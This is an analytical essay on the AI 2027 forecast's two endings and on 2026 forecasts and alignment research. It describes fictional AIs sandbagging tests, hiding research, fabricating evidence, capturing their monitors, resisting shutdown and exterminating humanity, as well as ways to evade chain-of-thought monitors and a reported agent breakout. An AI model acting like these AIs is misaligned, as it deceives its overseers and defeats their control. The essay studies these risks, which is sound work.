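# The slowdown and race endings of AI 2027, and whether the slowdown could happen

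## The scenario and where its two endings part

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the next few years of artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. The two endings share the same story up to October 2027. A leading American company automates its own research and ends up with an AI that secretly works against the company. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using that AI. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, and a successor of that AI later kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. The company restricts the suspect AI and, once it has more evidence, replaces it with one that people can understand, and humans keep control. This outcome depends on the vote, the return to a more transparent model, and a bargain with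 China.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario that got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first all-time in the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the material to make it readable. He takes no credit for the forecast itself in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

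Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They started with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular one. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which participants act out a crisis) and comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. They trust the early part more than the late part because, through 2026, they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research in the scenario, and they thought events could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than they wrote.

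### The shared story

The leading company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, which is fictional to avoid singling out a real firm. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, is also fictional. OpenBrain trains each model to follow a Spec, a written document of goals, rules and principles. It can observe whether a model behaves as the Spec demands, but it can't check whether the model has adopted the Spec's goals or only acts as if it had. A model is called misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended.

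OpenBrain bets on AIs that are good at AI research, and AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much they speed up that research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
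| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which supplies about half of AI progress, so June's tenfold multiplier speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The multiplier does include the time that experiments take to run, which is why 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, raise it only to 4. A high multiplier also cannot last. If human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but the cost might halve only five to ten times before the research hit diminishing returns.

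In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. A month later OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which thinks in a new way that AI 2027 calls neuralese. The models of 2025 do their longer reasoning in a chain of thought, written in words that people can read. Each piece of text carries little information. If a model chooses it from a vocabulary of 100,000, it carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly the size of a single number in the model's internal arithmetic. Neuralese feeds thousands of such numbers back into the model and may carry over 1,000 times more information, but in a form people can't read. AI 2027 concedes that the first AIs to automate research may still think in mostly faithful English, meaning words that show what drives the answer. Misalignment would then be much easier to spot, and the story would be "importantly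 different and more optimistic".

By June most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. Agent-4 arrives in September, better at AI research than any human, with 300,000 copies running at about fifty times human speed. It is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing research, and it treats the Spec as an irksome constraint. It intends to make its successor loyal to itself.

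OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this, but no proof, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid public anger, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, made up of government officials and OpenBrain's leaders. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain announces extra safety measures, which amount to an edit of the Spec and a little retraining. These make the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned.

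Agent-4, now more careful, works on its main assignment, designing Agent-5. It faces the same problem its makers failed to solve, how to build a more capable AI that shares its maker's goals. Its own goals are a tangle of drives, and it can't easily say which are the real ones. It puts the question off and gives Agent-5 a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. It also works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as orderly code, which makes the new system far more capable. OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company in November 2027. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are supposed to watch it, but the first two are obsolete, Agent-4 is on its side, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system.

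With access to the company's messages and email, Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and what would win its trust. It suppresses evidence that would alarm the committee and fabricates evidence that would reassure it, including a fake tool for reading AI thoughts that gives correct results in every test case but wrongly classifies Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. The committee grants it more autonomy. By December, two months after the vote, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals are consulting it, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day talking to it. That December is also the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately gave Agent-5 only ordinary powers of persuasion in this part of the scenario, and they think the plot would still work even if it were no better at politics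 than a typical corporate lobbyist.

The rest takes longer because Agent-5 prefers safety to speed. In 2028 OpenBrain releases it to the public, the economy booms, and the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military to join an arms race. Robot factories spread through special economic zones and by the end of the year produce a million robots a month. In 2029 a treaty that the AIs have shaped for their own ends replaces them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. People get used to cures and a generous basic income, and they trust the AIs more as the weeks pass without trouble. By 2030 the robot economy needs the land that people live on. Consensus-1 does not hate people, but they are in the way, so it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

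AI 2027 acknowledges that much of this is guesswork about minds smarter than its authors. The weapons and robots could all be different without changing the argument, which depends on the sequence of events in autumn 2027. Once the committee lets Agent-4 design its successor, nearly every later check relies on an AI that has a reason to defeat it.

### Forecast or recommendation

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible course. They then went back to the same branching point and wrote what they thought would most likely lead from there to humans staying in control. The slowdown ending is therefore their best guess at how things would go well, not a claim that they probably will. Even the branching point is uncertain, since they say in a footnote that Agent-4's scheming could very plausibly go undetected, in which case the committee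 would have little to vote on.

They also say neither ending is a recommendation. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch.

Some readers don't accept this and see *AI 2027* as mainly advocacy. At the fork, the website offers a green button for the ending in which people survive and a red one for the ending in which they die. These readers object that the layout pushes people towards a policy, whatever the authors say. The story is also detailed enough that a White House official could recognise their own role in it and carry it out, by gathering the country's computing power into one project and bringing in outside overseers.

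*AI 2027* anticipated a similar criticism in its fourth footnote, which a commenter quotes in a LessWrong discussion, *se gyges response to ai 2027*. The footnote says that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". That answers the charge about motive but not the question of how two coloured buttons affect a reader, and on that narrower point the critics seem right. Still, the slowdown ending would be an odd thing to campaign for, since it leaves a small committee in charge of superhuman AI. When the group wanted to recommend something, it wrote a separate scenario in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, as "not a prediction, it's a recommendation".

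### How the dates have moved

The title has misled people about the forecast. In April 2025 the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were somewhat later. Lifland's median was 2030 even for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone.

For a while events seemed to support the later dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, the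 climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. In July they raised the preliminary 65% figure to about 75%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already begun to shorten their own forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives their estimates of when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that the length of coding task an AI can complete was doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed.

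The larger shift came in November, after METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. (The 1.7 covers progress as a whole, while the multipliers in the story count only algorithms, so the two aren't directly comparable.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at under 4%. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely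 on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Being behind on the scorecard is compatible with being ahead on acceleration, because the grading averaged many things, including company valuations, while the November judgement concerned only how much AI speeds up AI development. The story's events of 2027 depend on that speedup, so it deserves more weight than a benchmark score.

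It is also much harder to measure. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with most of the most informative evidence redacted at Anthropic's request, and warned that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. If the true figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had published in a hurry, and they could not determine why their earlier model had missed the jump. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

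Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating that possibility as the baseline. The authors' own forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though in the same post they called for one, ideally a pause across the whole industry and then an international agreement.

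## The vote to slow down and how the lost lead is recovered

In *AI 2027*, when the Oversight Committee meets in October 2027, nobody can prove that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. People suspect it partly because copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks after Agent-3 adds random noise to the copies. These tasks concern how to give AIs the goals their makers intend. Noise should make a model worse at its work, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing the tasks badly on purpose. Probes, which scan a model's internal activity for particular topics, also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover even during unrelated work.

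The safety team's experiments also find that if a model were secretly hostile, OpenBrain's training would leave it hostile and the company's tests would miss it. Agent-4's good test results are therefore weak evidence that it is safe, but the experiments don't show that it is hostile. Less worried colleagues answer that probes raise many false alarms, and that an AI doing alignment research sometimes has to think about deception. They add that Agent-4 can't do much harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside a secure data centre.

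The leak to the *New York Times* turns this technical dispute into a political one. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause. The White House was already nervous because AI had kept surprising it for a year. Officials now worry about job losses and OpenBrain's power as well as misalignment. They consider replacing the CEO, back off after employees protest, and instead amend an existing government contract to create the committee.

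The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are passing in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned. They want to go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which they give Agent-4 more safety training, monitor it better, and carry on at almost full speed.

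In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the company does roughly what the CEO suggested. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so humanity's survival depends on two members changing sides. *AI 2027* attributes the vote for caution to public pressure and the members' own fears. Both are also present in the race ending, so the story never explains why the two members switch.

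The vote's narrow margin doesn't show how likely a slowdown is, because the vote happens only if OpenBrain catches Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it very plausible that a real company would fail to catch it. They didn't know how hard the company would look or how much expertise its staff would have, and Agent-4 might need to lie far less than it does in the story.

A 2025 interview gives a little evidence of how real officials might vote. The columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, so he would have been an undecided vote on this committee. Some readers concluded that he had come away from the story more afraid of China than of AI, while others were encouraged that he hadn't dismissed a pause.

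*AI 2027* doesn't report how often players in its tabletop exercises chose to slow down, but a participant in two later exercises run on the same format describes opposite results. In one, the US government was far more alarmed and competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the unusually alarmed and competent one, everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the US government's level of alarm matters more than China's.

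A less favourable result comes from Intelligence Rising, a separate game that academics have been developing since 2019, in which players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers warned that a race between technology companies generally emerges, and that the companies emphasise safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. The CEO's compromise fits that description well.

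### What a month of caution costs

By the time of the vote, Agent-4's progress multiplier has risen to 70, meaning that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a month with Agent-4 as unaided human researchers would in 70 months. Safer-1, the more transparent model that OpenBrain trains to replace it, barely reaches 20. Each month with Safer-1 instead of Agent-4 therefore loses 50 months of algorithmic progress at the human pace. Because algorithms supply only about half of AI progress, the overall loss is about 25 months.

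These figures can't simply be added up month after month, because research runs into diminishing returns. In the example that *AI 2027* uses to explain the multiplier, human researchers would reach the limits of what better algorithms can do after another five to ten years. That much research takes four to seven weeks with a multiplier of 70 and three to six months with a multiplier of 20. If OpenBrain used Safer-1 throughout, it would reach the same limits two to four months later than with Agent-4. The five to ten years are only an illustration, but in this example the delay would equal or exceed OpenBrain's entire two-month lead.

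The lead doesn't depend on the multiplier. If OpenBrain stood still, DeepCent would catch up in about two months, however fast both had been moving. This is roughly what happens in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain spends October training a worse model than it had in September, and the two companies have AIs of similar capability by December. In the race ending, DeepCent has fallen three months behind by November.

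### Taking over the rivals' computers

OpenBrain regains its lead by acquiring more computing power. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, against the five American companies that trail OpenBrain. He effectively shuts down their most advanced AI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but the remainder is scattered in small clusters, tied up in critical uses or too hard to secure. DeepCent has about 10%, so OpenBrain goes from having twice as much computing power as DeepCent to having five times as much.

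Having more chips matters more in late 2027 than it would have earlier. A company with fewer chips could once compensate with brilliant researchers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, but AIs now do all the research on both sides, and progress is limited by how many experiments each side's chips can run. In January 2028 OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, roughly matches the Agent-4 of October, so the slowdown has set OpenBrain back about three months. In February its successor, Safer-3, speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model.

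With five times DeepCent's computing power, OpenBrain has a multiplier only a third higher. At those rates it still gains 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress on DeepCent every month, as much as it was losing each month with Safer-1, until diminishing returns set in. OpenBrain also benefits from American cyberattacks, which, together with the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow the Chinese company by about 25% in December and 40% by February.

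The merger is the most doubtful step in the recovery. Five companies would have to give up the projects their futures depend on, and any of them could sue. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that the plan is legally and politically possible only because the rival CEOs agree to it. They don't sue, and they accept token payments instead of holding out for enormous ones. In return, they and many of their staff join the merged company, where they keep some power and can watch over a project whose safety record they distrust. That gives them a motive to agree, but it doesn't explain why all five would do so within weeks, since a company that held out could ask for more as DeepCent caught up.

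Some critics see the arrangement as the leading company's wish presented as a forecast, since the government removes its competitors and gives it their staff and hardware. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, also objected to the scenario's emphasis on a single leader. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others are close together and likely to stay so. Researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish some of their work, and spies steal some of the rest. In the story, the leader pulls away because it has the best AI to help with its research, but these leaks help its competitors keep up.

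Kokotajlo replied that over the previous six months he had moved towards the view that the race was neck and neck, and away from this part of the scenario. He still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess, because OpenAI's recent faltering might have closed the gap temporarily and one company could well be a couple of months ahead again in a few years.

If Harms is right, the order of events has to change. In the story, OpenBrain slows down in October and the government stops its American rivals in November. That works because the rivals are at least three months behind. If one of them were only two weeks behind, it would take the lead before the President had finished negotiating, and it might have an AI as dangerous as Agent-4. The government would have to stop all the leading companies at once, and a CEO about to win would be much harder to persuade than one who was losing.

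### Ten to twenty people in charge

An enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, oversees the merged company and so controls the most capable AIs in the United States. The Spec is vague about whom the AIs should obey, though it seems to put company leaders at the top. A few committee members fantasise about taking over the world. They could add hidden instructions to the Spec that make the AIs secretly loyal to them, and those AIs could build the same loyalty into their successors. Once AI-controlled drones and robots were stronger than the human army, the group could stage a coup without the support of any soldiers.

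Nobody in the story tries it, because some of those who could are not ruthless enough and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. A secret loyalty is also harder to hide in a model that reasons in readable English. The committee then rules that any change to the Spec needs the full committee's approval, and that its formal orders outrank those of any single member. It also adds an instruction to the Spec that the AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later AIs. Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AIs.

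These rules protect the committee's members from one another but give everyone else much less protection. At the time of the 2028 election, the President and some of his allies sit on the committee, while the opposition candidate has hardly any allies there. The election stays fair because enough members vote to keep it fair. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs, the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and the Vice President wins easily.

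Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge the danger. In a footnote they borrow an idea from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, in which a generation of "Conditioners" gains the power to shape all later generations as it likes. The Conditioners are the AIs in the race ending and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. An appendix lists safeguards such as training AIs to follow the law, testing military AIs to make sure they won't assist a coup, and giving many groups access to the same capabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues also warn there that some powerful people may resist these measures, and they leave the outcome open.

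One critic thought that *AI 2027* should have given more prominence to a company being on course to dominate the world, rather than leaving it in folded sections that readers have to click open. The AI Futures Project has since made the point more bluntly in *AI 2040*, which sums up what *AI 2027* predicted as either extinction or "irreversible concentration of power". By that summary, the ending in which people survive is also one to avoid.

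### Warnings and promises in 2026

OpenAI had its own warning in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

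This was firmer evidence than OpenBrain's safety team brings to the committee before the vote, because the agents had actually done something harmful. But it was evidence of a different fault. Agent-4 is trying to take control of the company's next model, and agents that break rules to learn about a test are not necessarily trying to do that. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The tagline of the episode, *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), was "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

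The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". The state's lawsuit, filed in November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court case can punish a company, but it works far more slowly than the committee in the story, which votes in the same month as the leak.

The industry's leaders did start to talk about restraint. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the new commitments that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, wrote that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The scenario deals with those incentives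 by having the government merge the competitors, whereas voluntary commitments leave them in place.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject on 30 November. He favours setting a pace for AI development, but still considers "stopping or pausing AI development" to be "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His position is nearer to the fictional CEO's compromise than to the safety team's request, but he argues for it openly, while the CEO in the story pretends to be neutral.

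Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. He did not think researchers were just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has an aligned model as capable as Agent-4 about three months after the vote. If Lifland's estimate is right, giving up a two-month lead and then recovering it would not provide nearly enough time.

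Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Speaking for himself in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that if China stole a model in the middle of rapid self-improvement, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own AIs going wrong. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 eight months before the vote, which creates a version of this problem. A larger lead would have made the safety team's case much easier to accept.

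The urgency of a pause depends partly on how soon AI research starts to speed itself up dramatically. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Patel (2026) on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, such an acceleration would produce AIs more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

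Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AIs can keep making research more efficient without more computing power or real-world data. If they can, each improvement helps them find the next, and ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that much faster progress will probably follow. He expects misaligned AIs to be in control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

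Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. The episode's tagline is an argument for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." But an early slowdown would lose much less progress. At the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026, giving up AI help for a month would lose less than a month of ordinary progress. In the story's October 2027, just changing to a safer AI loses about 25 months of ordinary progress.

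## Shutting down Agent-4 and building a model people can read

The committee's vote in *AI 2027* doesn't switch Agent-4 off. OpenBrain keeps using it, but locks the memory bank that its half a million copies share. Until then the copies could pass thoughts to each other directly. Now they have to write English messages on Slack, an office chat program, where weaker models are fast enough to read everything. Individual copies may still be hostile, but they can't easily coordinate, and they have to invent new lies to cover the old ones. The alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a lie detector. (OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but they raised so many false alarms that the company ignored them.)

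OpenBrain has only about ten people on the project with a year's experience of how to align superhuman AI. It brings in several dozen more from outside, who are less likely to share the company's assumptions. Together they review Agent-4's work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its inner workings. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about this work. They all give the same simple excuse, that the methods are too complicated for humans. But the questioners are experts, and when they press for details, the versions contradict one another.

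Using the new lie detector, the team learns that Agent-4 had mostly solved mechanistic interpretability. People could have understood its discoveries with some effort, but Agent-4 hid them so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

Police question suspects in separate rooms for the same reason, and it works only if the suspects haven't agreed on a detailed story. Agent-4's copies had weeks of shared memory in which to prepare one, so OpenBrain is lucky that they didn't. Agent-4 does plan for tests earlier in the scenario. It deliberately does badly on some unrelated tasks to try to spoil an experiment that might expose it, but OpenBrain is lucky again because the researchers use different tasks.

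### Four models in six months

The enlarged team argues over dozens of research plans and puts most of its resources into making the AI think in English again. The new model, Safer-1, starts from the same basic training as Agent-2, the last model before neuralese. OpenBrain doesn't train Safer-1's reasoning to look good, since that would teach the model to write good-looking thoughts whatever it intended. The team also adds paraphrasers, which reword the reasoning so that Safer-1 can't hide a code in its choice of words. For large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

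Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same things as Agent-4's did. But people can read its reasoning and would soon notice any serious plotting. The researchers repeatedly try different kinds of training and read the results to see which parts of the Spec the model has adopted. They produce many misaligned models before Safer-2, which is aligned. The better training might include hiding from the model that it is in training, having AIs debate each other to expose false claims, and using perhaps 40% of the computing power for alignment instead of 1%.

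Safer-3 returns to a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's. People can no longer follow its reasoning, so Safer-2 checks it for them. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any human in every field.

| Model | Date in the story | Can people read its reasoning? | Is it aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes |
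| Safer-3 | February 2028 | No, but Safer-2 can | Researchers accept the case that it is safe |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | Researchers disagree |

The story is unclear about who builds Safer-1. In the main text, OpenBrain has already shut Agent-4 down, but in a footnote the company uses Agent-4 to help train the new model because research now moves too fast for people to manage alone. Either Agent-4 helps before the shutdown, or OpenBrain restarts it with safeguards. Either way, an AI that has been sabotaging alignment research works on the model meant to replace it.

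The plan succeeds only if the models' written reasoning continues to reflect their actual reasoning and OpenBrain can get by with a weaker model for a while. The researchers must also need only weeks to train out the faults they find, and they must be able to use each aligned model to check that a smarter one is aligned.

### How optimistic the story is

Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an appendix that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They describe it as muddling through with luck, rude awakenings and an intense technical effort, and they wrote it partly to draw criticism from people more hopeful than themselves. They think many people, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and they would like those companies to write their own versions in about ten pages.

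Max Harms is harsher in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the views are his own. He considers the race ending the only realistic path and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. He accepts that the authors never meant the slowdown ending to be realistic, but guesses that he finds it even less realistic than they do.

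Many of the turns he doubts are political. He doesn't see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, since leaders used to managing people will ask for better oversight before they ask for a different kind of mind. He expects that if one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would take the models abroad and start again there. He also expects both governments to cheat on any agreement, and he finds the calm American election hard to believe.

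His technical doubts start with Agent-4, which he thinks would see the shutdown coming and take precautions. One reply was that openly defying OpenBrain would be riskier for Agent-4 than lying about research, because OpenBrain would punish defiance far more harshly. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario, treats it as plausible that an AI as capable and misaligned as Agent-4 would resist.

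### Whether the reasoning would show a plot

Safer-1 is under control only if its written reasoning shows what it is doing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can fail. A model may settle on an answer first and make up a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation that writing gives it, even though the words mean little. Or it may hide its real reasoning in a code. OpenBrain's paraphrasers address the third problem by rewording the text, but they can't reveal a motive that the model never wrote down.

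Researchers can test for made-up justifications by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that used the hint mentions it in its explanation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, reports that reasoning models in 2025 did so in only 1–20% of cases. The same survey reports faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 models that anyone can download, with training method predicting the score better than model size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, so a longer explanation is not a safer one.

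In another result from the survey, a standard kind of training that rewards a model only for correct answers lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning by 10–14 points without making the answers less accurate. Safer-1's reasoning could lose faithfulness in the same way, even though OpenBrain avoids training it to look nice.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked one model to predict another's answers to a series of questions, first without and then with the second model's explanation of its earlier answer to a similar question. The explanations made the predictions more accurate across 18 leading models, which is good evidence that models' accounts of themselves contain real information. But an explanation could help predict answers to ordinary questions and still leave out the motive a scheming model is hiding.

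The most advanced models have become harder to read since *AI 2027* came out. Davies and Bearman recount that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. According to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% on a test of whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

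OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and found it less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. The company's evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to. That is reassuring for everyday use, but less so for Safer-1, which is misaligned and would have its own reasons to evade its monitors. Its situation is therefore closer to those tests than to everyday use.

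Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. OpenAI believes its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July if it had been running. A model may also find it hard to work out a complicated plot without writing anything down. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but that limit protects people less as models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning.

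Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes. OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed this. Astra still writes out a chain of thought, so it falls well short of neuralese, but several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Kokotajlo raised the same concern with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

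OpenAI released Astra despite knowing that it was harder to monitor. OpenBrain instead accepts a much weaker model so that people can read its reasoning, but it can do this only because the government gives it its rivals' computers. Without that help, a company might soon abandon readable reasoning. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, one company sticks to readable reasoning because it values its reputation for reliability, but it falls behind and switches to neuralese.

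### Training out what the researchers find

Even if the reasoning is honest, OpenBrain has only about three months to turn a misaligned model into an aligned one. AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI help.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a simpler version of this job. The agents had to correct ten known failures, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in small open models. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on three to five tests, and tried again. For all ten failures, the model trained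 with the agents' top method outscored the original on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

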